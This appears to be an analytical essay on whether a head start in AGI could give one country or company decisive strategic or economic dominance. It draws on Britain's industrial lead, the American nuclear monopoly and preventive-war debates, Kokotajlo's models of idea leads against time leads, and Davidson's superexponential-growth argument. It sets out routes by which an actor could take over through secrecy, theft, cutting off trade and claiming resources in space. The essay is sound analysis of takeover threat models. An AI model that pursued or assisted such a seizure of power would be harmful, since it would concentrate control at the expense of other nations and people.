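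Britain kept inventing things that other countries used better. Inventors in Britain developed two of the main processes for making cheap steel, but the United States was producing more steel than Britain by 1890, and Germany was by 1900. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but before the First World War German companies were making most of the world's synthetic dyes.

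In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether a country becomes the leading economy depends most on how quickly it adopts general-purpose technologies, which have uses in nearly every industry, as electricity does. He thinks this matters more than inventing the most important new products and dominating the industries that make them, which is the common explanation. The gains arrive over decades, as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use the technology. To get them, a country needs a large supply of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

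Ding applies this to Britain's rise as well as its decline. In his account, Britain benefited most from the spread of machinery through many trades, and it had plenty of mechanics to install, repair and adapt it. The United States later did better at training mechanical engineers and spreading machine tools, though American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the innovations in the four industries most associated with its rise (steel, electricity, chemicals and cars). Germany's chemical industry was excellent but too narrow to make Germany the most productive economy.

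In a 2025 podcast by the think tank ECIPE, Ding says he asks only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, assuming it was the driving force. Size and economic structure also mattered. By 1900 the United States had nearly twice as many people as Britain, and plenty of coal, iron and farmland. Americans and Germans were also still moving from farms into more productive work, a shift Britain had mostly completed. Some economic historians think this shift, together with improvements in services, did more to close the income gap with Britain than any change in manufacturing productivity.

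Ding's theory suggests that the first controllers of AGI could lose the economic benefits to a country that puts similar systems to work in more offices, factories and laboratories. A modest delay in obtaining the technology might matter less than a shortage of people able to use it. The theory's weakness is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Nineteenth-century firms had to wait for engineers to finish their training, but a firm with AGI could run thousands of copies of a competent AI engineer. A shortage of skilled people, which is central to Ding's explanation, would then matter much less. Adoption would still take time, because the firm would need to rebuild its factories, change its procedures and satisfy regulators.

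### A second Great Divergence

Britain lost its lead to other countries that industrialised, while the rest of the world fell much further behind, in what historians call the Great Divergence. Europe and the United States together made about 23 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 86 per cent in 1900. Several industrial countries could dominate weaker ones, but none could dominate the other industrial countries.

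*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence. It compares countries by investment, model performance and adoption, and generally ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China, though the Chinese government was also spending heavily. The paper estimates that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's large computing clusters.

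The gaps in model quality were much smaller. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a Microsoft report in which only seven countries had a model among the top 200. The last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States, whereas Britain in 1860 had been decades ahead. If this pattern continued, AI could produce a divergence between a few countries and everyone else, with close competition among those few.

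The paper has two limitations here. First, it excludes AGI and considers only AI that partly replaces human labour. The estimates it collects of the resulting gain in GDP range from about 1 to 45 per cent. Second, the administration that produced it wants American dominance and presents its own policies as the way to get it. One of those policies is to export American AI technology. Britain's experience with machinery suggests that exports would bring income and influence but also help customers catch up, although customers learn less from renting access to a model than from buying a machine and taking it apart.

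### HMS Dreadnought

Britain had a shorter, purely military lead in 1906, when it completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought*. The ship had ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and its steam turbines made it faster than earlier battleships. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, which outnumbered any rival's. Germany commissioned its first equivalent in 1909, and the United States and Japan had been planning similar ships before Britain finished *Dreadnought*.

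Admiral John Fisher, the navy's chief, suggested more than once that Britain should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. King Edward VII thought the idea was mad, and no government adopted it. Britain was still ahead in 1914 because it had paid for more of the new ships than Germany had. Inventing them gave Britain a lead of only about three years and wiped out much of the value of its existing fleet. An AI breakthrough could similarly devalue a leader's existing assets by making older models, or the chips designed for them, much less useful.

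### How strong was America in 1945–1949?

The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In between, the American stockpile was much smaller than most people assumed.

| Year | Bombs, official figures | Bombs, higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

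The official figures are from the Department of Energy. The government kept stockpile numbers secret until 1993, when Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released those for 1946 to 1961, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The higher figures are from Scott Gartner's table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The official series is probably better, but in both, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948.

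Even these bombs were hard to use. The standard bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and a team of 39 took more than two days to assemble one. The Air Force had only about 30 bombers that could carry it, all based in New Mexico, and they would have needed airfields much closer to the Soviet Union. Crews had poor maps of Soviet territory and little idea where many of the important targets were.

In May 1949 a committee of senior officers reported on what would happen if the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities succeeded completely. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe and the Middle East. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so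 it would have had to rebuild its army before it could occupy the Soviet Union.

Secrecy kept most American politicians from knowing how few atomic bombs the country had. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Even President Harry Truman did not learn how few there were until spring 1947.

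The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient either. In June 1948 the Soviets blocked the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year until the blockade ended. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet leaders from shooting down the transport planes, but it had not deterred the blockade itself.

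### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority own or control all the dangerous stages of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards. It would have the right to inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the controls were working.

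The Soviet government wanted the order reversed, with the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it had good reasons to distrust the American version. Weapons and Warfare points out that inspectors would have interfered with the Soviet atomic programme early on, while the Americans might have found a way to keep their arsenal at the end. If the plan had failed halfway, the United States would still have had bombs and the knowledge to make more, and the Soviet Union would have had neither. The commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then prevented it from taking effect.

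Baruch's proposal shows that the American government was willing to consider giving up its monopoly, though on terms that would have protected its advantage until the last stage. A leader in AGI that offered to share control would face a similar problem, because its rivals would have to stop their own projects or open them up before they could be sure it would keep its promise.

In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union set up a high-level committee to build an atomic bomb. Weapons and Warfare credits the project's quick success to Soviet hard work, to spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and to an account of American methods that the United States itself had published. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, an estimate that was almost four years too late.

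### Why was there no preventive war?

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to force it to accept international control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) finds that such ideas were surprisingly widespread between 1945 and 1954. The asset was America's nuclear advantage, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew.

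Truman's government never adopted the idea. The shortage of bombs and bombers was sufficient reason until at least 1948, since an attack on the Soviet Union would probably have started a long war in which western Europe lost its freedom. Destroying only the Soviet atomic programme would also have been difficult, because American intelligence did not know enough about where it was or how far it had got. The mistaken estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in 1953 also made waiting look safer than it was.

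Public opinion and morality would have hindered American domination even with a larger arsenal. Americans wanted their soldiers home after 1945. NSC-68, the policy paper Truman received in April 1950, argued for a huge military build-up but rejected a surprise attack. It said that such an attack probably would not force a surrender, that many Americans would find it repugnant, and that allied countries would be even more hostile to it. *Containing the Atom* (Reid Pauly, 2010) argues that leading American officials deliberately worked to establish a tradition of not using nuclear weapons. It quotes Truman calling the bomb "an awful responsibility". In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children.

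It is hard to tell how much these scruples mattered before 1949, because practical obstacles also favored restraint. The years after the monopoly are a better test, because the United States was then in a much better position to win a nuclear war than it had been during the monopoly. The official stockpile grew to 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, and by mid-1950 the Air Force had more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. The Soviet Union had few bombs and could reach American cities only with one-way bomber flights.

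People openly argued for war in those years. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. On 1 September the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb facilities in a week. Trachtenberg shows that the shifting balance still influenced policy. In his account, American leaders were cautious early in the Korean War because they thought they were unready for a general war, and they became more willing to risk one as the country rearmed. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. His government formally ruled out preventive war the following year.

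The United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union during most of the American nuclear monopoly, and it decided against attacking when its chances were better. Its reasons were practical as well as moral. Even a successful war in 1952 would have killed millions of people, exposed Europe to invasion and left the United States with a ruined continent to govern.

### Would AGI remove these limits?

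AI companies, like early cotton mills, depend on skilled people who can change employers, and they sell their products abroad. But Moses Brown had a copy of Arkwright's frame and still needed Slater, who knew how to run it. AGI would combine the machine with the expert, so a country that stole an AGI system's files would get something like both at once, though it would still need a data centre large enough to run many copies. Theft could therefore close a gap in software very quickly while leaving a gap in computing power almost unchanged.

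AGI would also weaken the main reason Britain fell behind. The United States and Germany overtook it partly because they had more workers. A leader that could copy its workforce would be limited by chips, electricity and factories instead of population, so a small country with many data centres could stay ahead of a large country with few. That would not help a leader whose rivals could build data centres faster.

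The atomic bomb could destroy a city, but it was no use for governing a country, searching it for hidden laboratories or occupying it. A leading state's AGI systems might help with all three tasks by analysing intelligence, running surveillance and eventually controlling robots. They might also disable weapons with far fewer deaths than a nuclear attack would cause, which would weaken the moral and political objections that restrained Truman and Eisenhower. However, several states can now destroy their enemies' cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948.

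A leader in a gradual takeoff would probably share America's uncertainty about how long its lead would last. It might overestimate the time remaining, as American intelligence did, and wait until a rival had caught up, or it might underestimate the time and attack or seize control in a panic. Its advantage over rivals might also be greatest after its monopoly had ended. The United States needed years to turn a working bomb into hundreds of bombs with aircraft to carry them, and by then the Soviet Union had the bomb too. The first controllers of AGI would need time to build data centres, robots and weapons, so their best opportunity could come when their rivals already had AGI but far fewer of these.

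## Does a head start grow or shrink when everyone's progress accelerates?

When progress accelerates, the gap between two AI projects can widen by one measure and shrink by another. Kokotajlo later noticed that he had confused the two measures when he argued that a short lead could be decisive in a gradual takeoff. The same confusion underlies the common belief that any lead in AI will widen by itself once AI does the research.

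### How a short lead was supposed to win

Kokotajlo converted his 30-year conjecture into a lead of 0.3 to 3 years by assuming progress 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought leads of that length were common, but he still had to show that a project could keep one for several years while progress accelerated.

People often told him that the leader would then have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a deliberately simple model in which several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use every public idea plus its own secret ones, and it progresses in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most usable ideas, even if the others together discover far more. It progresses slightly faster than any other project, so it adds to its hoard faster and gets further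 ahead.

In the scenario Kokotajlo built on this, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. They live on investors' or government money, use the world's published research and keep their own results secret. The leader starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months midway through. Kokotajlo wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That looks like an arithmetic slip, since half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed is 5 to 50 years. Six months would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

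### Ideas and years

The larger mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was to treat a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. The idea lead is the number of useful discoveries that the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader stands now. The follower's speed connects them:

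clock-time lead ≈ idea lead ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is one year ahead. If shared progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secret ideas put the leader only a tenth of a year ahead, or about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

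The leader is also moving ten times as fast, but this doesn't preserve its lead, because both projects receive the same public ideas. The lead shrinks in clock time even if nobody steals anything. Kokotajlo concluded that if a project produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. A commenter thought the essay's main claim survived. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive advantage was still possible, but said his core argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

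### From complete secrecy to mostly public research

If every project hoards all its ideas, the follower passes through the same stages as the leader, only later. Suppose each project doubles its stock of ideas every year, and the leader has 200 when the follower has 100, which puts the follower one year behind. After three years they have 1,600 and 800, so the lead in ideas has grown from 100 to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart.

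He thinks it more realistic that the leader finds perhaps 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. Most of the acceleration then speeds up the leader and its follower equally. The leader's advantage in capability still grows a little, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level falls sharply.

Kokotajlo gives no equations, but a simple version of his model yields some. Let A be the number of ideas the leader can use, growing at a rate r, and let s be the share of its new ideas that it finds itself and hoards. The follower has B ideas, receives the same public ones, and is equally good at finding its own:

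dA/dt = rA

dB/dt = (1 − s)rA + srB

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the public ideas, so the gap D = A − B grows only through secret work: dD/dt = srD. If everyone's progress becomes k times as fast, the idea lead therefore grows by a factor of k^s, and the clock-time lead changes by a factor of about k^(s−1). The table shows how a tenfold acceleration affects a leader that starts 100 ideas and one year ahead.

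| Share of its new ideas that the leader finds and hoards | Idea lead afterwards | Clock-time lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 126 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 30 per cent | 200 | 10 weeks |
| All | 1,000 | 1 year |

After a hundredfold acceleration, the leader in the second row would be about six days ahead, and the one in the third row about two weeks.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that resembles the bottom row. Its supporters expect that once AI automates AI research, any gap can only grow, and at an increasing rate, making even a small lead insurmountable. This is right about the idea lead between secretive projects with similar resources, but it doesn't follow that the laggard will need longer to reach any given level.

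An article in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite view, that a leader's acceleration often helps its competitors catch up. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Because Google chose to publish, the example belongs near the top of the table and is little evidence of what happens when a leader keeps such a discovery to itself.

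### More computing power for the follower

Even complete secrecy keeps the leader the same number of months ahead only if a project's speed depends on its ideas alone. AI research also needs computing power, and both sides will probably have more of it later. The follower then reaches each stage with more chips than the leader had at that stage and gets through it faster, so the lead shrinks.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the remaining gap each month and so slows as there is less left to copy. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u is the initial ratio of its progress from diffusion to its progress from own research. In Gan's main example,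 a follower six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The 12-month catch-up time shrinks if both countries pause their AI research but keep adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after a two-year pause it would need 5.7, even though the capability gap had not changed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate any real country's lead.

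The toy model also assumes that progress is proportional to usable ideas, so 1 per cent more ideas means 1 per cent faster discovery. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), that speed-up must be more than 1 per cent for progress to keep accelerating in percentage terms with a fixed research workforce. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms suggest that it is not, unless further feedback loops add to it. If the speed-up is less than 1 per cent, two secretive and otherwise identical projects would stay the same time apart, but the idea lead would grow more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed.

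### Which kind of lead decides a conflict?

A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate others should depend on the lead in ideas rather than on clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that it depended on clock time, but that the lead needed would shrink as progress sped up.

Together, those two assumptions imply that the lead stays the same size when measured in ideas. Suppose the world gained 100 ideas a year during the Industrial Revolution, so that a 30-year lead was 3,000 ideas. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year is also 3,000 ideas. At a hundred times the speed, so is a 0.3-year lead at 10,000 ideas a year. If Kokotajlo's conjecture about the required lead is right, a lead that shrinks in clock time does not in itself hurt the leader, whose real problem is starting with too few secrets.

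How many ideas the leader needs to add depends on when the race starts. A one-year lead at the old pace is 100 ideas. If 90 per cent of research were public, a hundredfold acceleration would raise that lead to only about 160 ideas. To reach 3,000, the leader would have to find about three-quarters of its new ideas itself. But if it still had a one-year lead when progress was already ten times as fast, it would be 1,000 ideas ahead, and would need to find only about half of its new ideas itself to reach 3,000 by the time the pace had risen tenfold again.

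Both kinds of lead matter because some uses of an advantage are much slower than others. A cyberattack might take hours, so a leader with a large enough idea lead could launch one even if the follower was only five weeks behind. Missile defences and robot factories take much longer to build, so if the follower had the same designs five weeks later, the two sides would be building almost in parallel.

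The model also treats ideas as interchangeable, but a follower can match the leader's total without ever discovering the leader's most important secret. In the replies to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, one reader distinguished a broad advantage across many capabilities from an overwhelming advantage in one. Rapid public progress would erode the broad advantage, but a single secret, such as a reliable way to find submarines, could keep its value until somebody else discovered or stole it. On the other hand, if strength depends on the ratio between the two sides' ideas, public progress is worse for the leader than the idea lead suggests. A hoard that grows from 100 to 126 while the total grows from 1,000 to 10,000 falls from 10 per cent of the total to just over 1 per cent.

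### Can secrecy keep up with research?

In the original essay, Kokotajlo argued that leaks and successful spying would increase much less than research speed, because people would still work in companies and governments, and a human spy would still need years to rise through an organisation. After he corrected his model, a reader similarly argued that a project could build up a much larger hoard if discovery sped up while hoarding stayed about as easy as before. Kokotajlo agreed and thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, but he wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of clock-time leads.

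A project is much more likely to keep its secrets if it only has to keep them for a short time. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance each year of losing its main secrets. Its chance of keeping them is about 0.1 per cent over 30 years, 51 per cent over three years and 94 per cent over 0.3 years. Britain had to guard its machines for decades, whereas an AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few months.

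This comparison has two problems. AI might make theft easier as well as research faster, in which case the yearly risk would not stay at 20 per cent. A single theft would also yield more discoveries, because each month of work would produce more of them. Some readers doubted that a follower could learn to use stolen code in a few months, though the follower would have AI to help.

Secrecy protects only the leader's own discoveries, and the lead in calendar time also shrinks because of what everyone else publishes. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, a useful but modest gain for the leader.

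Secrecy also means giving up revenue. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, Christiano pointed out that companies sell access to their technology because the revenue pays for more research. A project that refused to sell would fall behind in computing power. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies could go for years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. But another commenter noted that an economy growing that fast would probably spend more on AI than even Google could match without earning something back. Kokotajlo accepted that a project that kept its technology to itself would lose some of its lead as its funding shrank relative to others'. A company can avoid part of this problem by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

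Isolation might even slow the leader's own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates competing blocs, none of which can sustain the feedback between AI and AI research alone. Each advance produces more than one further advance, on average, only because advances pass between the leading blocs. The competing blocs reach AGI in about nine years, sooner than the open research ecosystem in the same study, because they invest more. But they then take another 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, longer than in the open case. If the real world is similar, a leader that isolated itself completely would lose some of the acceleration that was supposed to make its lead valuable.

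### What survived: 30 per cent, and major powers

Kokotajlo kept two parts of his argument, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that such leads are fairly common. To get round the problem he had found, he suggested that making 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

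This is a guess, and the toy model only partly supports it. If the other 70 per cent is public, the leader finds 30 per cent of its new ideas itself. On the earlier numbers, it would reach 3,000 secret ideas by the time progress was a hundred times as fast only if it had an 18-month lead when progress was ten times as fast. The leader's position would be much stronger if its rivals also kept their ideas secret. With ten rivals making 7 per cent each and sharing nothing, the leader would be doing more than four times as much research as any of them.

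Thirty per cent is also a very large share for one company. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Google has only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power and doesn't use all of it for AI, while OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. Research progress depends on talent as well as chips, so a company's share of progress could be larger than its share of computing power. But to reach 30 per cent, it would probably have to be far more efficient than its competitors, merge with some of them, or get help from a government.

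Christiano's doubts were mostly about companies. He argued that by the time AI was transforming the economy, much of the world's spending would go on computers. A project with more computing power than all others combined would then account for a large fraction of the world economy and be more like a coalition of states than a company. If its share of the economy were small, investors must have badly undervalued computers, and he thought that would need explaining.

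Christiano did accept that a major power could pull ahead and win a war. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had thought the two of them disagreed about gradual takeoffs in general.

The concession makes the 30-year conjecture less applicable to companies, because that figure came from thinking about countries such as Germany. One commenter estimated that an AI project with a budget of a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match it. Another said the proper comparison was a single company sent back 30 years without the country around it. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller actors would need longer leads. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about that of 1970.

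A state can also fund secrecy in a way that a company cannot. Kokotajlo suggested that a government could let its companies sell AI and publish their research, tax the resulting growth, and spend the money on a secret project. The project would sell nothing, but its budget would rise with the economy, and it could use every public idea as well as its own. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a route to dominance in which the state's whole economy pulls ahead, because superexponential growth would keep widening a small initial lead.

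## Could a leading country turn its head start into economic dominance?

Tom Davidson asked this question in August 2025 in an article for Forethought, a research organisation. He imagined a country that attacks nobody and breaks no international norms, yet ends up producing more than 99 per cent of world output because it grows faster than everyone else. His conclusions were tentative, and he set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

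At present, a country's relative lead in output does not widen by itself. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at the same percentage rate, it will still be eight times the size in a hundred years. Davidson thinks AGI would change this once robots can also do physical work. A country could then quickly turn its output into more workers, which it can't do today, and those workers would produce more output, which could be turned into still more workers. Growth would become superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate would rise as the economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

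### An economy that speeds up as it grows

Davidson uses this equation for a country's output:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly an economy's size affects its growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.05, the leader starts with an output of 1, and the follower starts with 0.5.

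| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 0.67 | 3.3% | 3 |
| 18 | 10 | 50% | 0.91 | 4.5% | 11 |
| 19 | 20 | 100% | 0.95 | 4.8% | 21 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so something would have to slow its growth before then. Until that happens, the follower stays exactly 20 years behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars, but the 20-year lag becomes a far larger gap in output.

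The argument works without infinite growth. Davidson also considers a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years and the follower is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. World output today takes decades to double, so growth would have to accelerate enormously. Davidson finds this plausible because he thinks factories and AI workforces could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

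In both examples, the follower repeats the leader's path without buying or copying anything. Most of the objections Davidson considers are to this assumption.

### Trade and essential suppliers

Countries that trade with each other share machines, materials and ideas, so the trading bloc may matter more than the country. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would have 75 per cent and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. A country with less than half can't easily bargain for a larger share, because refusing to trade would shrink its own share.

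He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If the American economy similarly grew eightfold relative to the others, its share would reach roughly 70 per cent. The same calculation for China gives two-thirds. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one country over four centuries. Britain was also small enough to sell to a world market many times its own size, whereas a country that already produces a quarter of the world's output has much less room to expand that way.

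An alliance would start closer to the threshold. According to figures in the Forethought article, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent of world output, a majority they would lose if even Australia left.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips pass through many stages of production in different countries, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make such chips. Davidson answers that the leader might accept the loss. He imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, in which case a country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader could also stop trading gradually, or use the threat of stopping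 to get a trade deal that preserves its lead. If output doubles every year or even every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small sacrifice for dominance.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that both sides lose equally. Suppose the leader begins with 60 per cent of world output, then loses two-thirds of its output while the others lose one-third of theirs. The leader then has about 43 per cent of what remains, and the others are on course to outgrow it. A leader whose strength is mostly in software could easily be hurt more than its partners, because they would have more of the factories.

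Suppliers would also have bargaining power. Discussing the argument with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up in AI instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson replied that the most valuable knowledge is in people's heads and on computers with no internet connection, and that rebuilding ASML's factories would take months even with superhuman help. That delay could use up most of a six-month lead.

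### Would the technology spread anyway?

Of the obstacles to such dominance, Davidson takes diffusion most seriously. Countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. AI has spread in the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. China's DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

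Companies in the leading country would have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad. Davidson expects AGI to be most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might tell workers in Germany how to make better robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory owners could keep much of the profit. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, where each generation would build the next.

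An American firm that sells technology to a German one considers its own profit and ignores what the rest of the German economy will learn from the purchase. A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own companies poorer and block deals that raise national output. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to outgrow other democracies, given its competing companies and its attachment to free trade and democracy. He thinks an American-led bloc is more likely to try to outgrow authoritarian countries, since it already restricts their access to advanced chips.

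Kokotajlo thinks Davidson overrates diffusion. He argued in 2019 that leaks would speed up less than research, and he now adds that automated research would leak less. Once AI systems do the research, no employee knows the important secrets, so a rival has nobody to hire or bribe, and a human spy can't join a team made up entirely of AI systems. Kokotajlo also expects a leader with better AI to be much harder to hack.

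Products that the leader sells abroad would still reveal something about its technology, but Kokotajlo doubts that this would help other countries much. Their engineers would have to buy the latest product, take it apart, understand it and change their own production. At human speed, that would take months or years, and if the leader were progressing a hundred times as fast as normal, the product would be obsolete before they had finished.

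Davidson accepted that spying would decline, but he thought sales and publications spread far more technology than spies do. He also asked why AI should speed up copying less than inventing, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that the copier would have worse AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, AI at one point makes the leader's research a hundred times faster, while a project six months behind still has AI that is worse than the best human researchers.

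Davidson conceded that a country relying on the second-best AI might copy too slowly. But he expects the burst of software progress to end, after which followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up robots and factories took many more years, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expects the software progress and the physical buildup to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful physical capital when its rivals caught up in software. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Davidson estimates that they would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and he was unsure whether the doubling time could fall below three months soon after a burst of software progress.

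Kokotajlo's reply is strongest for a fast takeoff with one clear leader. If AGI arrives gradually, rivals will have capable AI during most of the period, and the human engineers he describes will be able to use it. Automated research would also not keep secret what a company chooses to sell. His point about employees still holds in a gradual takeoff, because hiring away staff should become a less useful way to catch up as AI takes over more of the research.

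### Breakaway blocs and the solar system

If a bloc outgrew the rest of the world, some of its members might then use the same strategy against the others. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

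The Forethought article gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do, and AI might help members make binding promises to stay together. Davidson puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc formed to defend democracy could expect that no smaller group inside it would have an equally strong cause, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. The answer about defending democracy is weaker for an alliance with barely half of world output, because a few members could threaten to leave and demand large concessions for staying.

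Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the solar system's energy would have an economy far larger than any on Earth. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take 90 per cent of these resources. Its rivals might see what was happening and claim their own share, or the first country to arrive might get nearly everything.

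A leading country could keep its advantage even if it claimed resources in space only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. As it approaches the limits of technology, its growth will slow and others will catch up. But if it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy by then, the other countries together will have only a ninth as much, even if their technology is just as good.

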